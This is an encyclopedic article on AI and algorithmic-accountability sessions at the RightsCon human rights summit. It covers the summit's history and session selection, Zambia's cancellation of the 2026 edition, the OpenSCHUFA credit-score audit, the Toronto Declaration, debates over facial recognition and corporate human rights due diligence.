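# AI governance and algorithmic accountability at RightsCon

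## What RightsCon is and how AI sessions enter its program

RightsCon is a summit on human rights and technology. Access Now, an international digital rights organization, started it in 2011 and still runs it. Activists, company staff, officials, academics and journalists meet for several days of short sessions, most of which participants propose and lead. In 2017, a track (a thematic group of sessions) on algorithms had seven entries. In 2019, the organizers' draft program listed 38 sessions under artificial intelligence. Their subjects included credit scores, refugee claims and drone strikes, and many were about how automated systems affect the rights of the people they are used to judge.

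### Access Now and the editions of the summit

Access Now is a nonprofit based in New York and, according to Wikipedia's *Access Now*, has staff in Brussels, Tunis and San José, Costa Rica. It gives technical help to activists under threat, lobbies on policy and makes grants. Its first summit, held in San Francisco on October 25 and 26, 2011, was called the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference. Activists played a large part in it. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Silicon Valley Human Rights Conference* (2011) singles out Alaa Abd El-Fattah, an Egyptian blogger whom the military had targeted and who used the event to challenge technology companies.

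The summit then went to Rio de Janeiro in 2012, back to San Francisco in 2014, to Manila in 2015 and to Silicon Valley again in 2016. RightsCon's list of past highlights includes, for Manila, a set of principles on when platforms are liable for what their users post and, for 2016, #KeepItOn, a coalition against internet shutdowns. The first highlight about AI dates from Toronto in 2018. The list may omit some early sessions on algorithms, but it suggests that algorithms were at most a minor subject at the first five summits.

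The table starts in 2017. Its figures come from the organizers' materials, including Access Now's *RightsCon Brussels Outcomes Report*. The figures for 2020 and 2021 are estimates calculated from the growth rates that RightsCon and RightsCon (2022) gave for later years.

| Year | Place and dates | Size | Track that held AI sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Brussels, March 29–31 | 250 sessions, 1,518 participants | Algorithmic Accountability and Transparency |
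| 2018 | Toronto, May 16–18 | 2,520 registered participants | Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Algorithmic Accountability |
| 2019 | Tunis, June 11–14 | 900+ proposals, 400+ sessions | Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Algorithmic Accountability |
| 2020 | Online | about 1,340 proposals | Several, among them Privacy and surveillance |
| 2021 | Online | about 1,050 proposals | – |
| 2022 | Online, June 6–10 | 1,170+ proposals | – |
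| 2023 | San José, Costa Rica, and online | 1,882 proposals, 638 sessions | – |
| 2025 | Taipei and online, February | – | – |
| 2026 | Lusaka and online, May 5–8 (canceled) | 500+ sessions planned | Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies |

### How a session gets in

Each program begins with an open call for proposals. The call for Lusaka ran from August 1 to September 12, 2025, with decisions due in December and a public list of sessions due in February, according to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2025). Each person could submit at most two proposals, but institutions had no limit.

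Under RightsCon's 2026 guidelines, people proposing sessions made their choices in a fixed order, starting with one of 18 categories. According to a copy of the form, *RightsCon26 Session Guidance*, they could also tick a theme that cut across categories, in which case a thematic advisor would review the proposal as well. The six themes included health, disability rights and gender justice, but not AI, although AI cuts across the categories at least as much as health does.

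Next the proposer states a goal, which determines the format. A dialogue has two or three speakers and an audience of 50 to 100. In a roundtable, 15 to 30 people comment on a project or policy, and a private meeting serves a similar purpose but is closed. Workshops teach skills. Lightning talks and technology demonstrations last eight to ten minutes. The proposer then chooses whether to hold the session online or in person and describes it in no more than 250 words.

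The proposals go to a Program Committee of outside experts, who read them category by category and apply five criteria. A session should be relevant to human rights and technology, original, open to diverse views, and designed so that the audience takes part. It should also be "actionable", with an achievable goal and a focus on finding solutions to a specific problem. That last criterion probably favors sessions on harms for which someone can already identify who is responsible and propose a fix. In consultations after the 2023 summit, some participants asked for more sessions that analyze a problem without having to solve it.

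RightsCon's 2026 program page lists 24 committee members, most of them from rights groups, universities and media organizations. None names an AI developer as an employer.

In the last step, Access Now and the committee review sessions across all categories and adjust the selection for region, gender and similar factors. Access Now refuses panels made up only of men, and in rare cases it pulls a session that breaks its policies. The 2023 program had 638 sessions, about one for every three proposals. Applicants that year asked for clear reasons when a proposal was rejected and more openness about the committee's work.

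The program is therefore a record of what people proposed and what reviewers accepted, and it is weak evidence of what Access Now thinks about AI. Better sources are the texts Access Now has put its name to, such as the Toronto Declaration on discrimination in machine learning, and its campaign against biometric surveillance. The separation is incomplete, because Access Now invites the committee it works with and runs some sessions itself, including three under the AI heading in the 2019 draft. But neither a company that defends facial recognition at RightsCon nor an activist who wants to ban it should be taken to speak for Access Now.

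### What algorithmic accountability means

The phrase in the 2017 track name is a demand that those who build or use automated decision systems explain them, answer for their effects and repair the harm. At a session in Brussels, the Human Rights Centre of the University of Essex asked whether algorithms used in areas from policing to healthcare can comply with human rights at all, and brought in experts from several disciplines to match legal principles with technical solutions. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, approached accountability through the region's history of dictatorship. Its session description, in Access Now's outcomes report, warns of powerful actors who profile people in secret and answer to no one.

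Two entries in RightsCon's *Draft Program Session List* (2019) are more concrete. AlgorithmWatch, a German watchdog group, presented a crowdsourced audit of the country's most powerful credit scoring system. Such an audit is an attempt to learn from outside what a company will not explain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed a session on remedy for algorithmic discrimination. Remedy means redress for the person harmed, such as an appeal, a correction or compensation, which an explanation alone does not provide.

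Human rights standards treat states and companies differently, so the obligations that apply to an AI system depend on who runs it. A state that ratifies a human rights treaty takes on a legal duty not to violate the rights in it and to protect people from violations by others, including companies. Companies do not ratify treaties, but they have a responsibility to respect rights under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They should avoid causing harm and address the harm they are involved in, even where local law requires less. This responsibility is a standard of conduct, and a court can enforce it only where a law gives it force.

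When a government uses an algorithm to sort refugee claims, the subject of a University of Toronto session in 2019, its own legal duty applies. A private credit scorer has a weaker responsibility, but the state also has a duty to regulate it. RightsCon sessions address both governments and companies, often in the same hour, and what activists can demand of each depends on these different obligations.

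### How the program sorted AI

Access Now's *RightsCon Brussels 2017 Programme* (2017) lists seven entries in the algorithm track, one of them a block of five lightning talks on algorithms and fake news. Even then, other tracks also had sessions on the subject. "The Frontier of Tech" included one on biometric technology in Latin America and another on the algorithms in period-tracking apps, and the track on fake news included one on how algorithms select what people see on social media.

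RightsCon's *Draft Program* (2018) lists 33 sessions under "Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Algorithmic Accountability". Four of these have titles about other subjects, including blockchain and tools for visualizing communities. At least seven sessions under other themes have AI, algorithms or automated bias in their titles, including one on bias in health apps and several on hate speech and fake news. The 2019 draft lists 38 sessions under the same heading, two of them with titles about other subjects, and at least seven relevant sessions under other themes. Judging by titles alone, the number of AI sessions rose from roughly 36 in 2018 to roughly 43 in 2019.

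These numbers are uncertain because both documents are drafts. The 2018 draft gives "250+" sessions in its introduction but lists well over 400, one of them twice, so it is not a reliable record of what took place in Toronto.

The sorting could be arbitrary. In the 2019 draft, Microsoft's session on regulating facial recognition is under AI, while the UN human rights office's session on how to control it is under privacy and surveillance. RightsCon grouped sessions by the theme their organizers chose when submitting them, and these two organizers chose different themes.

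AI sessions were scattered more widely in 2020. None of the first eight tracks in RightsCon's session list for that year has AI in its name, but at least four of them include AI sessions. Microsoft's session on AI and facial recognition is under privacy, one on AI in mental healthcare is under public health, and one on the use of AI in the Global South is under peacebuilding. "Busting myths about AI", which Access Now hosted with the Mozilla Foundation, is under civil society resilience.

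The vocabulary also changed. RightsCon (2022) listed digital authoritarianism, whistleblowers, the metaverse and blockchain among the trends in that year's proposals, but not AI. It did report many proposals about "shadowbanning" and "downranking", by which platforms quietly make posts harder to find. Platforms commonly use automated systems to do this, but a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss those sessions.

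By 2026, spreading AI sessions across several categories had become a rule at RightsCon. According to its program page, the category "Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies" was for sessions "where the focus is more on the tech than on the issues", and it also covered quantum computing, virtual reality and technology in space. RightsCon told proposers to submit a session on AI and content governance under "Content Governance", and one on AI and military technology under "Conflict and Humanitarian Action".

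If applied to the older drafts, this rule would have removed much of the AI theme. In 2018 it would have removed two sessions on automated content moderation and one on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2019 it would have removed the session on AI and online content by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and one on drones and kill lists by the legal charity Reprieve. Sessions on AI in elections or under data protection law would presumably have gone too, since both subjects had their own categories in 2026.

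The size of an AI track therefore cannot measure how much attention the summit paid to AI. The track can shrink while the subject grows, because sessions that involve AI can be filed under other topics. A usable count would have to check titles and descriptions across the whole program, using one definition of AI for all years. The result would still depend a good deal on whether that definition included automated newsfeeds or fingerprint databases.

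### How Zambia stopped the 2026 summit

The Lusaka summit would have been the first RightsCon in southern Africa. Access Now expected more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online. The organization had visited Zambia several times since 2024 and had signed a memorandum with the Ministry of Technology and Science. The government endorsed the event in a press release on April 26, 2026, nine days before it was due to open.

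Access Now's *A statement to our community about why RightsCon 2026 will not take place* (2026) is the main detailed source for what happened next, and it gives only one side. By this account, the ministry telephoned on April 27 to report that Chinese diplomats were pressuring the government because Taiwanese civil society participants planned to attend. Soon afterwards, immigration officers began telling arriving participants that the summit was off. The next day a senior official said informally that the summit would be cancelled or postponed, but could not explain where the decision came from. At 9:33 that evening, state-owned media announced that the government had "postponed" RightsCon.

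Access Now received the first official letter on April 29, over WhatsApp. In it, the ministry cited a need for "comprehensive disclosure of critical information" about the summit's topics and for alignment with Zambia's "national values". Democracy Without Borders reported that the government had earlier also mentioned pending security clearances for some speakers. Access Now responds that officials had known the program and the range of participants for months, and that much of this information was public.

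Several sources then told Access Now, again informally, that to get the postponement lifted it would have to tone down specific topics and exclude communities at risk, including Taiwanese participants, both in Lusaka and online. Access Now refused and cancelled the whole event. It could not have delayed the summit by just a few weeks anyway, because an event of that size takes more than a year to prepare. The Net Rights Coalition (2026), a network of digital rights groups, condemned the government's decision together with 132 other signatories.

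The evidence for Chinese pressure is serious but limited. Access Now has direct knowledge that a Zambian ministry blamed Chinese diplomats, and it had little reason to invent a dispute with a government whose support it had sought for two years. But the claim rests on a phone call, and the condition about Taiwanese participants was relayed by intermediaries whom Access Now does not name. The passages it quotes from the ministry's letter mention neither China nor Taiwan. Satter's *Advocacy group Access Now says major human rights conference was canceled* (2026), published by Reuters, reports that the Chinese Embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to questions. JURIST's *Rights group concerned over Zambia decision to postpone RightsCon 2026* (2026) adds that about $30 million of Chinese government money went into building the conference center and treats this as leverage. The funding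 may have given China leverage, but the article does not show that anyone used it.

Human Rights Watch offered a second explanation, which is compatible with the first. It read the government's reasons as an attempt "to control the summit's human rights agenda", and the reported demand to moderate topics fits that reading whether or not Beijing was involved. On balance, China probably did apply pressure over Taiwan, but it is much less certain that this pressure was the decisive cause, let alone the only one.

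### RightsCon Continues

More than 1,400 people answered a survey about what should come next, and only 13% preferred to wait for the 2027 summit. On July 7 RightsCon (2026) announced a substitute called RightsCon Continues. Its main event was a 24-hour online summit from September 22 to 23. RightsCon staff also planned to appear at other organizations' gatherings, including the Global Gathering in Portugal, a forum on internet freedom in Mauritius and Mozilla's MozFest in Barcelona.

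The September summit was planned with 50 to 65 sessions, compared with more than 500 for the Lusaka summit it replaced. Staff chose sessions from the Lusaka program that fit a common theme of resilience, solidarity and movement building, without a new call for proposals, and they dropped the aim of covering all 18 categories. The program therefore reflects the organizers' priorities more directly than an ordinary RightsCon program does, and comparing its AI content with earlier years would mean little.

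The announcements do not list an AI track or an AI session for that day, but they do list an AI session for MozFest. RightsCon (2026) scheduled "Digital Security and AI" for October 28 to cover the privacy risks of AI agents, claims about encrypted chatbots, and the growing ability of language models to find software vulnerabilities. The organizers wanted participants to agree on joint demands for the default privacy and security settings of commercial AI tools.

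## Discrimination and facial recognition as human rights violations

### Can an algorithm comply with human rights?

The University of Essex, which raised this question at its 2017 session in Brussels, also houses the Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project. The project's evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry includes a case that shows why the question is hard. ProPublica, an American newsroom, compared risk scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with who went on to reoffend. It found many errors and a racial disparity that disadvantaged Black defendants. The company behind the scores replied that a given score meant about the same risk for Black and white defendants. Both could be right, because they measured fairness differently. The Brussels program included an Access Now lightning talk on this problem, "In How Many Ways Can An Algorithm Be Fair?"

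The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, tried to move past arguments over definitions. Its session shared a title with its paper *Unfairness By Algorithm*, for which staff reviewed the literature on algorithmic discrimination and sorted it into two charts, one of harms and one of ways to reduce them. Such charts help people recognize harms but do not settle who is responsible for them. AlgorithmWatch's session, "Holding Algorithms Accountable to Protect Fundamental Rights", addressed that question. A year earlier, a EuroDIG workshop with nearly the same title, *Signed, sealed* (2016), had concluded that societies were "just starting" to work out responsibility and liability for algorithmic decisions.

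### The audit of Germany's credit scores

Banks, landlords and phone companies rely on scores from Schufa, Germany's largest credit scorer. Schufa holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organizations (vzbv). In early 2018, when Schufa's formula was secret, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany started OpenSCHUFA, the audit that AlgorithmWatch presented in Tunis in 2019.

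Since the organizers could not inspect the formula, they collected its results. Volunteers asked Schufa for the free report they were legally entitled to, waited weeks for it to arrive on paper, photographed the main table and uploaded it. AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* (2018) explains that they could also give their age, gender, country of birth, income and postcode, so analysts could look for discrimination. Data journalists at Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk then converted the photographs into text and compared the scores.

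About 30,000 people requested a report from Schufa, but only about 3,000 uploaded one. Columbia Journalism Review's *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019) attributes the gap to the paper format and the lack of reminders, which the organizers could not send because they had chosen not to collect email addresses. The number of reports in the final analysis is uncertain. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* puts it at roughly 2,000, but also lists a Spiegel article on methods with 2,800 in its title.

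The journalists found that older people, women and people who rarely moved tended to score better. Many people had poor scores despite having no defaults on record. According to Open Knowledge Foundation Germany (2018), Schufa had at most three data points on almost a quarter of the people in the sample, yet it gave scores to two decimal places, such as 97.41%. A person's score also depended on which version of the formula a bank used. In one case, scores from versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10 percent.

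These findings have serious limits. The volunteers selected themselves, and people who suspect their score is unfair are probably more likely to send it in. The organizers had hoped to correct the sample by recruiting from missing groups, but they gave up after May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect and Schufa began to put less information in its free reports. The analysts also could not tell how much age, sex and moving house each contributed to a score.

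More importantly, the audit had no record of who later repaid their debts. Open Knowledge Foundation Germany concluded that a procedure is "broken" if it gives bad scores to people without debts or defaults, but a score is a forecast, and a person who has never defaulted can still belong to a group that defaults more often. To show that the scores were wrong, the audit would have needed to compare them with later defaults, much as ProPublica compared predictions with reoffending. It did show that scores varied with traits people cannot change, which is a good reason to demand an explanation.

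At the time, Schufa answered the editors' questions at length but forbade them to quote or even summarize the answers, AlgorithmWatch reported. On its website, Schufa names its two statistical methods, logistic regression and gradient tree boosting, and states that independent experts have confirmed their scientific quality. The Open Knowledge Foundation objects that Schufa itself pays for such reviews.

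Schufa has since replaced the score. According to PwC Legal, the new one uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 data points, and a person with no payment problems automatically gets 264 of the 999 possible points. The audit may have contributed to the change, but EU court rulings on credit scoring are a likelier cause, because Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention* places Schufa's announcement of a more understandable method after them. Complaints about transparency continued, and vzbv collected them in its June 2026 report. A month later, two German news organizations reported that Schufa also kept an archive of old loans and settled debts that people assumed it had deleted. Schufa admits that the archive exists but rejects the word "database", according to PPC Land's *SCHUFA faces injunction over shadow database on 69 million consumers* (2026). AlgorithmWatch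 has started a petition to have the archive erased, according to the privacy group noyb's account of the dispute.

### The Toronto Declaration

Deciding when a disparity revealed by an audit is a violation, and what should happen next, requires a legal standard. Amnesty International and Access Now tried to provide one for machine learning, in which a computer derives its rules from examples, by leading the drafting of the Toronto Declaration. The drafting committee included Privacy International, Paradigm Initiative Nigeria and academics. On May 15, 2018, more than 30 experts from civil society, the public sector and academia spent a full day working on the text, and the two organizations launched it at RightsCon the next day. Access Now (2018) names two endorsers at the launch, Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation. None of the eleven committee members came from a technology company,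 although much of the declaration is about what companies should do.

Amnesty International's *The Toronto Declaration* (2021) applies the existing right to equality to machine learning and does not propose new rights. It uses a UN definition under which unequal treatment counts as discrimination if it has the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's rights, so discrimination can be unintentional.

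States have heavier duties than companies. A public body must check a system for discrimination before buying or building it, where possible, and for as long as the system runs. It should disclose where it uses machine learning, explain clearly how the system reaches decisions, and let independent experts audit it. In high-risk contexts, it should not use systems that are too opaque for meaningful accountability. A state keeps all these duties when it hires a contractor. States must also pass binding laws against discrimination by companies.

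Under the Declaration, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding, preventing and accounting for the harms they cause. They should look for rules that seem neutral but disadvantage a group, consult the people affected and submit risky systems to outside audits. If there is a risk of discrimination, their disclosures may include technical specifications and samples of the training data. If the risk is too high or impossible to reduce, companies should not deploy the system in that context.

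This last rule seems to have become stricter after the launch. In an earlier version of *The Toronto Declaration*, companies need only "consider not deploying" such a system. That version matches the wording on the launch page, Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018).

The Toronto Declaration recognizes that remedy is difficult in practice because a person may not know how a system reached a decision, and the organization using it may be unable to explain. Redress therefore also depends on the duties to disclose and document. Under the declaration, companies should create a visible complaints process and make someone responsible for it, subject to appeal and judicial review. States should settle who is legally responsible for a system's decisions and provide reparation, which can include compensation, sanctions and guarantees that the harm will not recur. The trade publication IT Business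 complained at the time, in *Machine learning systems that discriminate violate human rights, Toronto-based declaration says*, that the remedies were not spelled out. The complaint is partly fair, since the full text lists kinds of remedy but sets no deadlines and names no body that a victim could turn to.

### A hiring model that is accurate and unequal

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. According to the employer's records, 500 applicants in group A and 200 in group B would do the job well. In both groups, the model accepts 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones.

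| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants accepted | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants accepted | 100 | 160 |
| All applicants accepted | 500 (50%) | 320 (32%) |
| Share of those accepted who are suitable | 80% | 50% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups and makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both, but it rejects 68% of group B and 50% of group A. An acceptance is also less reliable in group B, where half of the people accepted are unsuitable.

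Better engineering cannot fully remove the conflict. Let p be the share of suitable applicants in a group, t the rate at which the model accepts them and f the rate at which it accepts unsuitable ones. The share of accepted people who are suitable is then pt / (pt + (1 − p)f). If t and f are the same for both groups and neither is zero, this share differs between the groups whenever p does. Even a perfect model, with t at 100% and f at zero, would accept 50% of group A and 20% of group B, the shares who are suitable. The dispute over the Florida risk scores involved this kind of conflict.

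The Declaration settles part of the case. The employer cannot defend the model by citing good intentions or the model's overall accuracy. It must investigate the gap. It must also question the records, because the Declaration warns against "self-fulfilling markers of success". If "suitable" means that past managers gave good ratings, and those managers underrated group B, then the figure of 200 is too low and the model repeats their prejudice. The employer must then correct the measure of success or stop using the model.

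If the records are sound, the Declaration gives much less guidance. It does not specify whether acceptance rates, error rates or the reliability of acceptances should be equal across groups, or how large a gap is acceptable. American federal guidelines from 1978 generally treated an acceptance rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is 64% of group A's, so the model would fall below that threshold. The Declaration also has no test for when the needs of a job justify an unequal result, which many courts have to decide.

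The other gap is enforcement, because the Declaration has no legal force, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Toronto Declaration calls on algorithms to respect human rights* notes. Access Now described it at its launch as providing a "legally binding" framework, but that is true only of the treaties behind it, which bind states. Unless a state legislates, the company that wants to use a system also decides whether its risks are too high.

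There is little evidence that later laws drew on the Declaration. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has similar measures, such as requiring checks for bias in training data and requiring some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. But the Act does not cite the Declaration, and many other groups had proposed the same measures. In 2020, Canada's foreign ministry used a RightsCon session to consult civil society on a joint statement about AI and human rights by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments. By then diplomats were also treating AI as a human rights issue, but they may not have taken this approach from the Toronto Declaration.

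### From fair systems to forbidden ones

The Declaration's rules against using a system mostly concern discrimination, as did much of the early criticism of facial recognition. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. A company can respond to such a result by improving its software. Activists who object to the surveillance itself need a different argument, because a system that recognizes everyone equally well is also better at tracking everyone.

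A 2017 working schedule from RightsCon listed a lightning talk on how proprietary facial recognition affects "Social Identity & Human Agency", a broader concern than error rates. In Tunis in 2019, Microsoft held a session on regulating the technology and used the title to ask whether faces deserve as much protection as phones. The company had been asking for a law since 2018. Its president, Brad Smith, proposed independent tests for bias, public notice, human review of important decisions and, in most cases, a court order before police could track a particular person. In 2020 Microsoft held a session on cameras and "protecting rights", a few weeks after saying it would not sell facial recognition to American police until a national law regulated it.

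Other organizers at the 2020 summit wanted to stop facial recognition. The RightsCon session list includes a talk by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts on its campaign to ban government face surveillance in the state. According to the title, one million people were protected, with "6 million to go". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spoke about the fight against US government agencies' use of the technology. The Brazilian institute IRIS and Access Now held a strategy session on a Latin American declaration, "Nos ven la cara", a pun that means both "they see our faces" and "they take us for fools". Korean groups led a session on face recognition and state surveillance in East Asia after the start of the pandemic.

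### Whether to ban or regulate

Supporters of a ban on facial recognition often begin with the technology's mistakes. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, ten of whom are on a police watchlist, and the system recognizes nine of the ten. If it also wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the others, it produces about 100 false alerts, so more than nine in ten alerts point to the wrong person. The error rate can be much lower than this. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Errors can still affect mostly one group, and each can lead police to stop an innocent person, but they don't justify a permanent ban on their own because engineers can reduce them.

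The better argument against live identification is that it does harm even when it works. Police have to scan everyone who walks past to find one suspect. People who expect the state to identify them at a protest, a clinic or a mosque may decide to stay away. Supporters of regulation answer that a law can restrict searches to serious crimes, require a judge's approval and make police delete the faces that do not match.

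Such rules help only as long as governments keep them. Once the cameras are in place, adding names to the watchlist is easy, and a new law can expand what they are used for. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. A parliament can also repeal a ban on facial recognition, but a government without the equipment would then have to buy and install it, which takes time and is hard to hide.

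The case for regulated use rests mainly on emergencies, such as the search for an abducted child. Opponents respond that police have other methods and that rare successes cannot justify scanning a whole city. The first point is weak, since other methods will sometimes fail, and anyone who supports a ban has to accept those failures. They are probably worth accepting to ban live identification in public places, where the system scans everyone. The argument for a ban is less persuasive for comparing one photograph from a crime scene with a database of people already convicted, and it hardly applies to unlocking a phone with one's own face.

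### The campaign against biometric surveillance

The Ban Biometric Surveillance coalition grew out of a 2020 "Solve My Problem" session, a format that gives participants extra time to plan a strategy for one difficult problem. According to RightsCon, 25 more organizations and over 500 individuals joined at the 2021 summit. In an open letter that June, the coalition called for a ban on facial recognition and other remote biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance or discriminatory targeting. It rejected technical fixes and legal safeguards as inadequate for these uses.

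Governments have only partly met the demand. By the time of the ACLU's talk, several Massachusetts cities had banned their own agencies from using face surveillance. The state law of December 2020 regulates it instead, generally requiring police to get a court order for a search, except in an emergency.

The EU went further with Article 5 of the AI Act, which since February 2, 2025 has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to respond to an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

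Even then, a country must pass its own law permitting the practice, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an urgent case, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The Act also bans the untargeted collection of face images from the internet or camera footage to build recognition databases.

This falls well short of what the coalition wanted. The ban on live identification does not apply to shops or stadiums acting on their own account, which fall under data protection law, and the Act exempts national security. Police may also run facial recognition on recorded footage, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. When they are looking for a particular suspect, they generally need approval within 48 hours. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December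 2027.

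## What governments and companies owe: regulation, corporate accountability and generative AI

Most AI products are legal and will stay legal, so banning a few uses leaves open what companies and governments owe the people affected by the rest. At RightsCon, the usual answer for companies is human rights due diligence, which the Toronto Declaration also calls for.

### How due diligence works

The UN Guiding Principles divide due diligence into four steps. A company identifies the harm it does or could do, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action works, and communicates the results. It has to repeat these steps whenever the product or its use changes, which for an AI model can mean every few months. A company that has caused or contributed to harm also has a separate responsibility to remedy it.

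A company that sells an image generator can foresee that some people will use it to make fake sexual images of real women, meant to drive them out of politics. *RightsCon 2025 in Taipei* (2025), by OKF Germany, the foundation behind the Schufa audit, reports that speakers on a panel there described such images. The speakers added that attackers choose languages in which Meta's moderation tools have had too little training, such as Hindi or Cambodian.

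To identify the harm, the company has to consult people outside it, such as women politicians and the helplines that victims call. It then ranks harms by how severe they are, how many people they affect and whether anyone can undo them. Fake sexual images rank high because nobody can take them back once they spread. The company is not allowed to offset this harm against the product's benefits to other users.

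The company could act on this by blocking requests for sexual images of real people, or by not letting users upload photographs. It should also press businesses that build its generator into their own apps to do the same.

Tracking is harder than it looks. Suppose testers send the generator 100,000 abusive requests, most in English and the rest in Khmer, Cambodia's main language.

| | English | Khmer | Total |
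|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Blocked | 88,200 (98%) | 6,000 (60%) | 94,200 (94%) |
| Not blocked | 1,800 | 4,000 | 5,800 |

Khmer accounts for a tenth of the requests but 69% of the failures. If the company reports only the 94% figure, it will be accurate but will hide that the filter protects Khmer users least.

Remedies have to reach a woman who has probably never used the product, so a complaint form for customers does not help her. She needs a public channel in her own language, fast removal of whatever the company hosts, and perhaps compensation. The company cannot delete copies on other sites, which is a good reason to spend more on prevention.

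Due diligence shares the Toronto Declaration's main weakness, which is that companies judge themselves. Laws have so far only partly changed this. According to ReliefWeb, a UN working group found that states are moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation on AI, but with broad exceptions and no agreed definitions. The group wants governments, too, to assess AI's effects on human rights when they buy or use it. The EU's 2024 directive on due diligence is binding, but it applies only to very large companies and mostly leaves out what customers do with a product, so it would largely not cover the fake images in the example.

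### What companies brought to the sessions

Nokia held a session on due diligence in Toronto in 2018. Telecom companies had begun to publish their assessments, and panelists seem to have accepted the need for them. According to Access Now's *Outcomes Report*, they discussed when to carry out an assessment, when to hire outside experts and how to make the process part of daily work.

Microsoft's session that year, "Accountability for AI: Remediating bias in machines", covered the first two steps, finding bias and acting on it. Access Now's summary mentions a better understanding of risks and opportunities, but no commitment from Microsoft to any particular test or remedy. Integrate.ai, a Toronto company, was more specific. It brought a draft white paper on responsible AI for consumer businesses, asked participants for comments and then published a framework. The framework covers six stages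 of building a system, from defining the problem to maintaining the product, but has no stage for remedying harm to people.

In Tunis in 2019, RightsCon scheduled "Beyond the Hype", a panel on AI and human rights in telecoms. The speakers included staff from AT&T, Vodafone and BT, and the moderator came from the GSMA, the industry's trade association. BT's speaker was the lawyer responsible for its program for implementing the Guiding Principles. The only speaker from outside the industry was an analyst at Ranking Digital Rights, which scores technology companies on their published policies.

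Ranking Digital Rights also hosted its own sessions. In 2018 it argued that weak company policies lead to violations of privacy and free expression, and that activists must document cases systematically if they want companies to change. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and rights groups, has taken part in every summit since 2011, according to its *Looking Back at RightsCon 2025* (2025).

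At RightsCon 2020, the UN human rights office's B-Tech Project, which applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies, held a strategy session on risks that come from a company's business model. A platform that earns more the longer people watch has an incentive to promote whatever holds their attention, even after it corrects a biased algorithm. At the same summit, Microsoft hosted "In conversation with Brad Smith", a session with its president. RightsCon's published session list gives only titles and hosts, so it shows that Smith took part but not what he argued or promised.

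### Three government initiatives

Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, used the Toronto summit to work on a Canadian position on AI and human rights. Access Now's report mentions the session only in a photo caption. Canada's later record is mixed. In February 2025 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on AI and human rights, but its domestic AI bill had lapsed a month earlier when the parliamentary session ended.

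The ministry's 2020 consultation had a clearer result. The Freedom Online Coalition published its joint statement on AI and human rights that November, a few months after the session. The statement criticized repressive uses of AI and urged governments to respect human rights in their own use of it, but set no penalties. It is unclear how much civil society's comments changed the text. The coalition kept working on the subject, and its Task Force on AI and Human Rights met alongside the Taipei summit in 2025, according to its *FOC Engagements at the 2025 Rightscon Summit*.

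The effort to write a code of ethics for technologists produced less. Samantha Power, then head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and Anne-Marie Slaughter, chief executive of the think tank New America, launched it at the online summit in June 2022. Their organizations would support drafting the code, according to New America's *CALL TO ACTION* (2022). A year later, the planned code had become "guiding principles", and a RightsCon roundtable was still looking for a process to design them, according to New America's *Code Word, Ethics* (2023). The project's brief, New America's *Guiding Principles for Technologists Could Bolster an Inclusive Digital Future*, collects findings and next steps and states that it "is not a set of guiding principles".

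The project has also lost its government partner, USAID. *What the RightsCon Cancellation Means for Digital Rights*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the Trump administration eliminated the agency. RightsCon's 2026 program page still listed the code among the government initiatives the summit had launched.

A finished code would have been hard to enforce anyway. A medical board can take away a doctor's license, but most software engineers don't need a license, so they could ignore the code with little to fear. Engineers who refused an order because of the code would also have had little protection.

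### How generative AI entered the program

RightsCon participants discussed machine-made media well before ChatGPT. At the 2018 conference in Toronto, one panel considered what the lack of international rules for autonomous weapons could teach about automatically generated fake news, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *RightsCon 2018* (2018), an account from a technology trade group's blog. In 2020 WITNESS, which helps people film human rights abuses, held a session called "Deepfakes solutions for who?" and used its full title to urge participants to focus less on American politicians and more on the rest of the world.

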